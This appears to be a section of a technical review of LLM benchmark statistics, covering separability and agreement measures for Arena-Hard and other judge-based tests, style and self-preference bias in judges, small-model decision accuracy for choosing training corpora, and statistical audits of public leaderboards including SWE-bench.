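Li and colleagues defined three measures for judging a benchmark, including separability and agreement with confidence. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Agreement with confidence gives a pair 1 point if the benchmark and the reference both separate the two models and put the same one ahead, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. These points are then averaged over all pairs.

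The pair-rank Brier score measures how well a benchmark predicts the reference ranking. For each pair of models, the bootstrap gives a probability that the first is better. The score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome in the reference ranking, which is 1 if the first model ranks higher and 0 if it ranks lower. Lower scores are better. For a forecast made with 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 if the forecast is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. At 60% confidence, the values are 0.16 and 0.36.

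In an invented example, model A scores 60, B scores 58 and C scores 52, each with an interval of ±2 points. Human voters clearly rank them B, A, C.

| Pair | Benchmark | Voters | Agreement | Probability given to the voters' order | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Intervals overlap | B ahead | 0 | 8% | 0.84 |
| A and C | A clearly ahead | A ahead | 1 | Nearly 100% | 0.00 |
| B and C | B clearly ahead | B ahead | 1 | Nearly 100% | 0.00 |

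Separability is 67%, agreement is 67% and the Brier score is 0.28. One confident mistake has made the Brier score worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% for every pair. If the voters had put A ahead of B, the Brier score would fall to 0.002, while separability and agreement would stay the same. If the voters had clearly ranked the models A, C, B, the pair B and C would score −1 and agreement would fall to zero.

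The Brier score treats the reference order as certain even for two models that the voters could not separate, so a benchmark can score better or worse on such a pair by luck.

### What the 2024 comparison found

Li and colleagues compared their test with two others that use a judge model: MT-Bench, which has 160 prompts, and AlpacaEval 2.0 LC, which has about 800 and corrects for the length of answers. They used 20 of the leading models on Chatbot Arena in April 2024, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They computed confidence intervals from 100 bootstrap rounds.

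| | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 22.6% | 83.2% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 26.6% | 82.5% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.800 | 0.642 | 0.779 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Of the 190 pairs that 20 models form, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 166 and MT-Bench only 43, yet their Spearman correlations with the human ranking are nearly the same. This can happen because a rank correlation uses only the order of the scores and ignores their confidence intervals. Suppose 20 models have true scores spaced 1 point apart, and each is measured with an interval of ±5.25 points. Two intervals don't overlap only if the measured scores differ by more than 10.5 points, which is true of about a quarter of the pairs. The measured order would still have an average Spearman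 correlation of about 0.92 with the true order, because errors of that size mostly swap models that are a few places apart.

MT-Bench also has a better Brier score than AlpacaEval, although it separates far fewer pairs. Even when two models' confidence intervals overlap, a benchmark can give one of them a 90% chance of being better, and that forecast improves its Brier score if it is right. AlpacaEval's forecasts were more confident, so the score penalised its mistakes more heavily. MT-Bench ordered these models fairly well but was poor at showing which differences to trust, so an evaluator who looked only at separability would have thought it nearly useless.

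By the stated definition, a pair that the benchmark doesn't separate scores 0, so agreement can never exceed separability. The reported agreement does exceed it for Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, so Li and colleagues must have averaged over fewer than the 190 pairs. The widely quoted figure of 98.6% agreement with human rankings comes from another comparison, in which they adjusted both rankings for writing style.

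### How strict is the interval rule?

Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the scores are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. An ordinary test for independent scores at the 5% level requires a gap of only 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors. Requiring separate intervals is therefore like testing each pair at a level of about 0.6%. The models also answer the same prompts, so a paired test is possible. By Wang's rule of thumb, it would typically require a gap of about 1.96 standard errors, half the gap at which the intervals separate.

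On the Arena-Hard-Auto leaderboard, for example, GPT-4o mini scored 74.9 (interval 72.4 to 76.8) and Mistral Large 2 scored 70.4 (interval 68.8 to 72.5). The intervals overlap by 0.1 points, so the pair counts as not separated, even though a test that treats the two scores as independent gives a p-value of about 0.002.

Some strictness is useful when there are 190 pairs to test. If all 20 models were equally good and their errors were independent, the interval rule would separate about one pair by mistake, compared with nine or ten for separate tests at the 5% level. The rule is less strict for pairs that include the baseline model. The baseline's score is exactly 50 by definition, so its interval has zero width, and another model needs to be only 1.96 standard errors away to be separated from it. GPT-4-0314 was both the baseline and one of the 20 models, so this applied to 19 of the 190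 pairs.

The intervals are also rough. With 100 bootstrap rounds, the lower end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three lowest results, and repeating the procedure would typically move it by about a quarter of a standard error. Li and colleagues resample individual comparisons, but each prompt supplies two, and these are hardly independent. The intervals are therefore probably somewhat too narrow, which partly offsets the rule's strictness.

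A larger problem is that separability depends on which models are compared, as well as on the benchmark. The top five models on the same leaderboard, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 79.3 to Athene-70B at 77.6, all have overlapping confidence intervals, so separability among them is 0%. With the same prompts, judge and baseline, separability is 100% among Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen2 72B and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, because none of their intervals overlap.

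A second comparison, in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues, 2024), used ten models. It found separability of 80% for Arena-Hard and 73.3% for AlpacaEval, both lower than the figures for 20 models. Chatbot Arena's separability rose from 85.8% to 100%, but it had collected more votes by then, so the change in models may not explain all of the rise. Separability figures are comparable only when they come from the same models, and they are more useful when those models are about as close in performance as the ones the reader is choosing between.

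### Confident separation on the wrong trait

Separability measures only how consistent a benchmark's judgments are. Li and colleagues drew 250 random prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Their judge separated 75.6% of the model pairs on these prompts, but the resulting order had a Spearman correlation of only 0.455 with the human ranking. When they instead chose 250 WildChat prompts with the quality filter used for Arena-Hard, separability rose to 86.7% and the correlation doubled to 0.915. The filter mainly made the order more accurate, which the rise in separability barely reflected. The result also counters the possible objection that Arena-Hard matches the Chatbot Arena ranking only because its prompts come from the same website.

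The choice of judge has a similar effect. Li and colleagues scored the Arena-Hard answers with four judges:

| Judge | Separability | Agreement with confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.069 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 66.7% | 0.170 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 84.8% | 0.064 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.6% | 65.6% | 0.196 |

As a judge, Claude 3 Opus separated slightly more pairs of models than Gemini 1.5 Pro but agreed with Chatbot Arena's human voters much less often. In the data of Raju and colleagues, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each separated 38 of 45 pairs, but agreement with the voters was 84.4% for GPT-4o and 66.7% for Llama. Chatbot Arena separated all 45 pairs, so the number of pairs each judge reversed can be worked out from these figures. GPT-4o ordered all 38 pairs as the voters did, while Llama matched them on 34 and confidently reversed the other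 four.

Judges can also reward style. Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about how to write. It scored 44.5 by default, 53.5 when told to explain everything in as much detail as possible, and 37.5 when told never to use markdown, the formatting code for headings, bold text and lists. Intervals on the leaderboard extend about 2.5 points to either side, so by the interval rule the benchmark would have separated all three runs of the same model. Adding prompts would not fix this, because with enough of them even a judge that always picked the longer answer would separate almost every pair of models.

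The remedy is to add style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γz))).

Here z measures how the two answers differ in style, and γ, estimated from the votes or judgments, is how much that difference matters. For length, z starts from the difference in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) divided by the total for both answers. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. Three similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists. The strengths β estimate how the models would compare if they all wrote in the same style.

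With this adjustment, Llama 3.1 70B scored 41.7 by default and 39.8 when asked for detailed answers, so asking for detail no longer raised its score. Gemini 1.5 Flash still scored 75.5 by default and 62.5 without markdown. The instruction to avoid markdown may have made its answers worse in other ways, or the adjustment may be incomplete. An adjustment can also remove too much, because a longer answer sometimes contains more of what the user needs.

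Like the judge, people prefer long, well-formatted answers. Comparing their rankings cannot reveal a preference they share, and may even make a biased judge look accurate. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the human votes for style as well, using votes on difficult English prompts. Against this adjusted reference, adjusting the benchmark's scores for style raised its Spearman correlation from 0.949 to 0.986, while separability fell slightly, from 87.4% to 86.8%. The higher correlation is good evidence that the benchmark predicts what voters prefer once style is set aside, but it does not establish that the preferred answers are correct, since voters may miss errors in subjects they don't know.

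A judge may also favour models from its own developer. Compared with the human ranking, GPT-4-Turbo placed five OpenAI models 0.6 places higher on average and four Anthropic models 0.8 places lower. Combining its judgments with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro put the OpenAI models an average of 0.4 places lower than in the human ranking and the Anthropic models 0.4 places higher. With so few models, these shifts are only weak evidence of bias. The combined judge also had the highest separability (89.5%) and agreement (91.5%).

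### Checks that need no outside ranking

Human votes are expensive, and many subjects have no trusted ranking. Developers can instead use the order of larger models as the reference for smaller ones, as decision accuracy does. Some researchers have looked for checks that use only the benchmark's own results.

Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, pool items from many benchmarks and rank models with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. They use separability in a different sense, taken from voting theory. If model A leads model B in each of two datasets, A should also lead B when the datasets are combined. They split the items of four existing benchmark collections into random halves, found the pairs of models that both halves ranked the same way, and counted how many kept that order in the full data. Plackett–Luce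 and Bradley–Terry preserved the order of every such pair. Elo ratings, which depend on the sequence of comparisons because they change after each one, preserved between 83% and 96%.

This check tests the method for combining results. A plain average of complete results always passes, because a model with the higher average in both halves must have the higher average overall, however poor the items are. The check also leaves out every pair of models that the two halves rank differently, though these pairs would show that a benchmark is unreliable. Counting them instead would give the swap rate.

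In another experiment, which comes closer to measuring separation, Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues ranked the models on random samples from the pool and compared each ranking with the one from all the items. The average Kendall correlation was 0.78 with 100 items, 0.93 with 1,000 and 0.98 with 10,000. When the items all came from a single subject, such as neuroscience or law, the correlations were 0.68, 0.83 and 0.91. Single-subject rankings therefore disagreed with the full ranking more than the small number of items alone would explain, which suggests that models differ in which subjects they are good at.

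Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, published in January 2026, propose a discriminability score that needs only each model's average:

score = (s/m) × √(share of pairs more than 2 points apart),

where m is the mean of the models' scores and s is their standard deviation. They applied it to 15 benchmarks with 11 open-weight models, and consider values above 0.4 good and values below 0.2 minimal. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, got 0.74. MATH-500, with 500 questions, got 0.16.

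Their published averages are enough to check what causes this difference. The last row of the table uses Wilson intervals, a version of the usual confidence interval that still works when a model scores zero.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 | 500 |
| Mean score | 19.4% | 71.5% |
| Standard deviation between models | 14.8 points | 11.9 points |
| Discriminability score | 0.74 | 0.16 |
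| Same formula with error rates | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Pairs with separate 95% intervals | 13 of 55 (24%) | 36 of 55 (65%) |

The models' scores are only slightly more spread out on AIME than on MATH-500. AIME gets a much higher discriminability score mainly because the formula divides by the mean, which is low on a hard test. If an evaluator reports the share of wrong answers instead of right ones, the gaps between models stay the same size, but MATH-500 gets the higher discriminability score. A measure of how well a test separates models should not depend on whether evaluators count right or wrong answers.

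The formula also doesn't account for the number of questions. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so a single lucky answer can create a gap larger than the 2-point threshold. Llama 3.1 70B solved seven problems and Qwen3 8B solved eight, and the formula counts the pair as different. On MATH-500, a 2-point gap takes ten questions. MATH-500 separates nearly three times as many pairs as AIME under the interval rule, even though its discriminability score is lower.

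Like separability, the score depends on which models are tested. When Qian and colleagues bootstrapped it, the 95% interval for MATH-500 ran from 0.09 (minimal discrimination) to 0.52 (good). Their models ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, so even the higher scores are weak evidence that a benchmark can separate closely matched models.

Qian and colleagues combine discriminability with two other measures. One is a benchmark's average Kendall correlation with the other benchmarks in its field, which serve as the reference ranking. AIME had the lowest correlation of all 15 benchmarks, at 0.52, as expected for a test with so few questions, but it still got the highest combined score. Agreement with other benchmarks is also limited evidence, because they may share the same faults.

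The other measure counts how often a smaller model passes an item that a larger one from the same family fails. These reversals made up about 12% of comparisons on SIQA, a test of social reasoning, and about 1% on ARC, a science test. Reversals can reveal faulty items, but the measure favours tests that are too easy or too hard, because an item that every model passes or every model fails can never produce a reversal. This may partly explain ARC's low rate, since the models' scores on it reached 95%.

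### When the outputs are easy to tell apart

"Separability" has another meaning in work on human preferences. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) asked raters to compare two models' summaries of 100 news articles, with five different pairs of summaries per article. The raters picked the same model in all five comparisons only 46% of the time. A model's output varies between runs, and two models often write similar summaries, so the preferred model can depend on which summaries the raters see.

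Generation separability estimates how easily two models' outputs can be told apart on a single prompt. Evaluators sample five outputs from each model, A and B, and calculate three average similarities: among A's outputs, among B's outputs, and between the two sets. Generation separability is the larger of the first two minus the third. If A's outputs have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, B's have 0.6, and the similarity between the models is 0.5, the result is 0.3. If the similarity between the models were 0.78, the result would be 0.02, and a rater would have little basis for a consistent preference. Raters were more consistent on prompts with high values, so the measure can help evaluators choose prompts that are worth paying people to judge.

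A score based on how much two models' responses to a prompt differ does not measure whether either model is better. Two equally helpful responses can get a high score because their styles are completely different. Some of the high scores that Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta found came from models that interpreted an instruction differently and wrote answers of very different lengths. Conversely, two almost identical summaries would get a low score even if one had a crucial number wrong and a rater who checked it would always prefer the other.

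## Training experiments: do small-model rankings hold for larger models?

A developer training a large language model often has several candidate training corpora but can afford only one full run. Developers usually train a small model on each corpus, score the models on benchmarks, and train the large model on the corpus that produced the best scores. This works only if the corpora would rank in the same order at full size. Checking that requires training the larger models too, so researchers have done it only at modest sizes.

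### Decision accuracy

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora, mostly public collections of web text with different filtering and mixing. The models come in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each combination of corpus and size with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. The reference ranking orders the corpora by the performance of their 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over the three seeds.

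Decision accuracy is the share of corpus pairs that the small models put in the same order as the large ones. If C pairs agree, D pairs disagree and there are no ties, then

decision accuracy = C/(C + D),

Kendall's correlation = (C − D)/(C + D) = 2 × decision accuracy − 1.

The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. If the small models rank 240 of these pairs in the same order as the large models, decision accuracy is 80% and the Kendall correlation is 0.6. Random guessing would give, on average, 50% accuracy and a correlation of zero.

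Ranking models with 150 million parameters predicted the order of larger models with about 80% accuracy on the average of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy varied widely between individual benchmarks. The order on ARC Easy, a school science test, was predictable with about 100,000 times less computation than the target models needed, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions from small models were hardly better than chance. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extending it to 1 billion parameters, but none gave better decisions for the same computation than ranking models of one size.

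Even a perfect method might not reach 100% decision accuracy, because the reference ranking is noisy too. For some corpora, the standard deviation of 1-billion-parameter models' scores across seeds was up to 2 points, and averaging three runs reduces that only to about 1.2. Decision accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although misranking two nearly equal corpora matters very little to a developer.

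### Signal, noise and their ratio

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell which benchmarks support such decisions. They used 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. For the ranking test, they took the DataDecide models from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They define two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score)/mean score of the models,

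noise = standard deviation of a model's scores at its last few checkpoints/mean of those scores.

Suppose 25 small models average 40% on a benchmark, with a best score of 43% and a worst of 37%. The signal is the gap between best and worst divided by the average, or 6/40 = 0.15. One model scores 39.0, 40.4, 39.6, 40.8 and 40.2 at its last five checkpoints. These scores have a mean of 40.0 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the noise is 0.71/40.0, or about 0.018, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 8.5. In the ranking test, Heineman and colleagues averaged the noise over all 25 small models. Because signal and noise are both divided by a mean score, the means nearly cancel in the ratio. It therefore makes little difference whether evaluators count right or wrong answers, whereas that choice does matter for the discriminability score in *Benchmark²*.

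If the noise is normally distributed, a higher signal-to-noise ratio should make rankings more reliable. If the 25 models are evenly spaced, neighbours are 0.25 points apart, and comparing one checkpoint from each ranks them correctly only 60% of the time. Most pairs are further apart, so this method ranks about 90% of all 300 pairs correctly. Doubling the noise halves the ratio and lowers that share to 81%.

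In the experiments, the ratio of signal to noise tracked decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.791, but neither signal nor noise did so alone. HellaSwag had little noise, but the models' scores were also close together. ARC Challenge, a harder science test, spread the models out but had noisy scores. MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had almost the same signal (0.054 and 0.056), but CommonsenseQA had 2.5 times as much noise. With 150-million-parameter models, decision accuracy was 89% on MMLU and 69% on CommonsenseQA.

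The largest gap is a crude measure of spread because it depends on only two models. Heineman and colleagues chose it from about 20 measures because it best predicted decision accuracy, so the correlation they report is probably slightly too high. The standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean predicted decision accuracy almost as well, so the result doesn't depend on using the largest gap.

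### Separating models that all fail

The most effective change was to replace the usual score with bits per byte. Evaluators give a model the question and calculate the probability it assigns to the correct answer text. Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes, so lower values are better.

Suppose a correct answer is 20 bytes long. Model A gives it a probability of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, and model B gives it 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Both models would normally fail the item, but A scores 1.5 bits per byte and B scores 1.0, because B gives the answer a probability about a thousand times higher. A continuous score like this can show progress well before a model starts to succeed, while its pass-or-fail score is still zero.

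The table compares the two kinds of score. The signal-to-noise ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters, and decision accuracy measures how well the order of models with 150 million parameters predicts the order of those larger models.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
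| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Decision accuracy rose on 90% of the benchmarks. A high ratio does not guarantee high decision accuracy, however. CommonsenseQA and BoolQ have much higher ratios in bits per byte than HellaSwag, but far lower decision accuracy.

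The 76.7% on GSM8K is for predicting the large models' bits per byte, not how many problems they solve, because Heineman and colleagues' formula uses the same score for small and large models. Magnusson and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which they scored small models by the probability of the correct answer and tried to predict the large models' ordinary accuracy. On two coding tests, MBPP and HumanEval, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80%. On two mathematics tests, including GSM8K, it stayed near chance, and it passed 80% only when they scored the large models by probability as well. Perhaps models with 1 billion parameters solve so few of these problems that their order by accuracy is mostly luck, which no small-scale score could predict.

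A continuous score may also measure something other than the ability to answer. In the DataDecide experiments, the total probability of all the answer options, including the wrong ones, predicted the order of the large models about as well as the probability of the correct option. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect whether a model has seen text on the subject, which is useful for choosing a corpus but isn't the same as knowing the answer. Ordinary accuracy tended to become the better predictor as the small models' training computation approached that of the large models.

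Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extended the idea from short answers to whole worked solutions. A small model reads a solution written by a stronger model and predicts each token from the ones before it. The score that worked best on the DataDecide models is the share of tokens that were among the small model's top five predictions, with common tokens weighted more heavily. It reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about 1/100,000 of the computation used to train the target model. Ranking small models by ordinary accuracy took about 10,000 times as much computation to match that. Unlike the GSM8K figure, this result is for predicting the large models' ordinary accuracy. However, Patel and colleagues picked this score from 80 candidates after seeing how each performed, so it may do less well on new corpora.

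### Filtering subtasks and averaging checkpoints

Many benchmarks combine smaller tests, some of which add more noise than signal. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. The top 16 subjects gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full benchmark. On AutoBencher, a set of about 33,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, decision accuracy was 5 points higher with the top six subtasks than with the full set.

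These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the ratios used to choose the subjects came from the same 25 corpora used to test the choice. The filtered benchmark also covers only 16 of the 57 subjects, so a developer who cares about all of them would have to check that the order on those 16 matches the order on the rest.

Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may reveal poor questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which an earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of questions, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence because, if both lists come from all 57 subjects, chance alone would produce an average overlap of about seven, and an overlap of ten or more about 8% of the time.

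Averaging scores across checkpoints requires more evaluation but no extra training. With scores measured in bits per byte, using the mean of the last five checkpoints for both the 60-million and the 1-billion-parameter models raised the decision accuracy of the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On single benchmarks the changes were under 2 points, and a few were negative. Even then, the 30-benchmark average predicted the models' order much less accurately than ARC Challenge alone, which reached about 95%.

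*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes how the developers applied these ideas. They scored small models in bits per byte, dropped the noisiest benchmarks, and excluded others from averages that those benchmarks would have dominated.

### What checkpoint noise leaves out

Neither checkpoint noise nor decision accuracy measures data noise. Decision accuracy misses it because the small and large models answer the same items. If a test has many questions on a topic that one corpus covers well, models trained on that corpus may score highest at both sizes, and decision accuracy will then be high. On a new set of items, models trained on another corpus might score highest.

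Heineman and colleagues give two reasons for their choice. The first is that item-based standard errors miss a source of error. AutoBencher has 33,000 items, so the usual formula gives it a standard error of less than 0.3 points. Yet it had the highest checkpoint noise of the six benchmarks in their test of sample size, higher even than a random sample of 300 ARC Easy questions. Adding items cannot remove this noise, because the model changes from one checkpoint to the next.

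The second reason is that evaluators can rarely afford to train the same model many times, which is the best way to measure training noise. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, varying the starting values in ten and the order of the training data in the other ten. Benchmarks that were noisier between these runs were also noisier between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Checkpoint noise is therefore a good substitute for the noise between runs, but evaluators still need a separate estimate of data noise.

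A more basic limit is that the reference ranking comes from larger models' results on the same benchmark, so a benchmark that measured the wrong ability at every model size could still have perfect decision accuracy.

The target models are also tiny by current standards, and a benchmark's ratio changes with model size. Using outside models trained with similar amounts of computation, Heineman and colleagues found that the ratio for SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, fell from 8.7 at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.9 at 32 billion, while the ratio for Minerva MATH rose from 2.3 to 10.2. Developers therefore need to choose benchmarks that suit the size of the model they are training. Patel and colleagues know of no collection like DataDecide for reasoning tasks, so nobody can yet run the same check on the tests that matter most for current models.

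### When the training or scoring method changes the order

The DataDecide models of a given size all used the same training settings, whatever the corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that developers tune the settings to the corpus they choose, and that this can change which corpus is best. The most important setting is the learning rate, η, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They approximate the benefit of one step as

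reduction in loss ≈ ηg − ½η²h,

where loss is the model's prediction error on a separate set of text, g measures how well the step's direction suits that text, and h measures how quickly the benefit fades as the step gets longer.

In an invented example, corpus A has g = 10 and h = 100, and corpus B has g = 8 and h = 40. At a learning rate of 0.01, A reduces the loss more, by 0.095 against 0.078. At 0.1, B reduces it more, by 0.6 against 0.5. Wang, Wu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public corpus and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. A slightly higher learning rate changed which corpus gave better results, both on loss and on the average of five benchmarks.

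Their remedy is to train the small models at a very low learning rate, so that the first term decides the order. They compared 23 corpora and tuned the larger models separately for each one. At standard learning rates, the small models' ranking by loss had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with that of the larger models. At much lower rates, it was above 0.92 for all three small models they tested. The 80% from DataDecide still applies to developers who keep their settings fixed, but it may be too high for those who tune. The larger models in the learning-rate study had no more than about 1 billion parameters.

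The other option is to tune the small models thoroughly, but this takes many runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that only 7.9% of the settings they tried came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They needed 256 settings per size to predict larger models' loss accurately, and with 16 they could not see a reliable trend. However, they compared model designs, and they expect comparing corpora to require different techniques.

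The scoring method can matter as much as the training. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) used two reasonable methods to score six Norwegian models, each with 2 billion parameters and its own training corpus. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.6, so they agreed on the order of only three of the 15 pairs of models. The corpus that came first under one method came last under the other. The methods differed in five ways, including whether the model saw the answer options and whether its score was accuracy or the probability of the correct answer.

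Qian, Samuel and colleagues had no larger models to provide a reference ranking, so they compared scoring methods by three other criteria: whether scores rise steadily during training, whether they are clearly above chance, and whether the models keep their order from one checkpoint to the next. A method could meet all three and still favour the wrong corpus. By these criteria, the best way to score small models is by the probability they give the correct answer when they aren't shown the options. For models with 7 billion parameters or more, accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions becomes competitive.

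## Audits of public leaderboards

An audit of a public leaderboard takes its response matrix and works out which of the displayed differences are larger than chance would explain.

### The resolution ratio

Kotawala divides the number of items a benchmark has, N, by N*, the number it would need to detect a gap as large as the one in the table:

resolution ratio = N/N*, where N* = (2.80 × σ/δ)².

This is the earlier calculation for 80% power, with the observed gap used as δ. Kotawala calls a pair resolved if the ratio is at least 1, meaning the observed gap is at least 2.80 standard errors. A gap of 1.96 standard errors is already significant but has a ratio of only about 0.49, so two models can differ significantly and still be unresolved.

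Kotawala acknowledges that the ratio contains no more information than the p-value, but a designer can use it to estimate how many more items the benchmark needs. To check this, Kotawala drew random samples of N* items for three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points. McNemar's test was significant in 80% to 83% of the samples, as intended. But N* is very unreliable for very close pairs. On Winogrande, a test of everyday reasoning, two models split their 241 discordant items 121 to 120, which makes N* about 2.4 million. If one item had changed and made the split 122 to 119, N* would have been about 270,000.

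A common shortcut for calculating N* gives about half the correct number of items because it includes the noise in only one model's score, while a comparison contains noise from both. Suppose two models score 65% and 60%, and their results on the items have a correlation of 0.30. The shortcut multiplies a textbook figure of 736 items by 1 − 0.30, which correctly adjusts for pairing, and gives 515. But the 736 leaves out the second model's noise, and the correct answer is 1,028. With 515 items, a true gap of 5 points would be significant only about half the time. Kotawala does not say how many published evaluations contain this mistake.

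### Two general leaderboards

Kotawala first examined five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard v1, an older ranking of open-weight models. The five models form ten pairs on each test, and 11 of the 40 pairs were unresolved.

| Gap between the models | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
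| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 |

The overall share of 28% is low mainly because more than half of these pairs are over 5 points apart. Adjacent models on a leaderboard usually have much closer scores.

The second test compared neighbouring models in the top ten for MMLU-Pro on the leaderboard's next version. Even with 12,032 items, it could not separate four of the nine pairs. The table shows four of the nine pairs, and its last column accounts for the grouping of items into 14 subjects.

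| Places | Gap | Discordant items | Items needed | Items needed, with subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 points | 360 | 778 | 778 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 points | 2,947 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 points | 3,134 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 points | 1,471 | 13,086 | 24,632 |

The first and third rows have similar gaps, but the models in fifth and sixth place disagree on nearly nine times as many items, and separating them takes about seven times as many items. The models in eighth and ninth place differ significantly (p = 0.008) but miss the 80% target. An ordinary McNemar test would separate six of the nine pairs.

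Grouping multiplies the number of items needed by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the average number of items per subject, here 859, and r is the correlation between the models' differences on items from the same subject. For the models in fourth and fifth place, r is only 0.036, but the design effect is about 31, because the lead comes largely from particular subjects. With this correction, six of the nine pairs are unresolved. When Kotawala resampled the subjects 1,000 times, the count was five or six in all but one case.

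More questions on the same 14 subjects would barely help. For the models in fourth and fifth place, even an unlimited number per subject would be equivalent to only about 14/0.036, or 390, independent items, fewer than the 433 needed to separate them. The higher count applies to rankings on new subjects, and the lower one applies to rankings on these 14.

### What the leading coding agents have in common

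The largest audit so far covers SWE-bench. Liu and colleagues analysed 254 submissions: 134 to Verified, 84 to a smaller set called Lite, 24 to the full Test set and 12 to Multimodal. They define a benchmark's effective size as the number of items that some, but not all, of the compared systems solve. On Verified, the effective size falls steeply as the comparison narrows to the top-scoring systems.

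| Systems compared | All solve | None solves | Effective size | KR-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 (7%) | – |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 (21%) | – |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 (33%) | 0.475 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 (42%) | 0.722 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 (64%) | 0.940 |
| All 134 | – | – | 468 (94%) | 0.994 |

Smaller groups of systems are more likely to agree on any given task, which explains some of this fall. But the top two systems disagree on only 36 tasks, and they would disagree on about 165 if their successes were unrelated.

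Liu and colleagues argue that broken tasks do not explain the shared failures, citing difficulty ratings that people made before any of these systems existed. The raters expected 49% of the 285 shared successes to take an engineer less than 15 minutes, but only 14% of the 51 shared failures. Difficulty therefore matters, but the ratings do not show that the hard tasks are free of faults. OpenAI later found serious faults in more than half of the difficult tasks it audited, so many of the 51 may be both hard and faulty.

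The solution sets are also nested, so the stronger system solves nearly everything the weaker one does. Nesting, the share of the weaker system's solved tasks that the stronger one also solves, is 378/396, or 95%, for the top two. Among the 16 systems that solve at least 370 tasks, the median is 93.5%, compared with 77.4% if each system's successes fell on tasks at random. This baseline treats all tasks as equally hard, so even two unrelated systems could exceed it if both found the same tasks easy. The high figure therefore shows that the leaders succeed on mostly the same tasks, but not that they work in the same way. Combining the top two would also gain little, because at least one of them solves 414 tasks, only 18 more than either solves alone.

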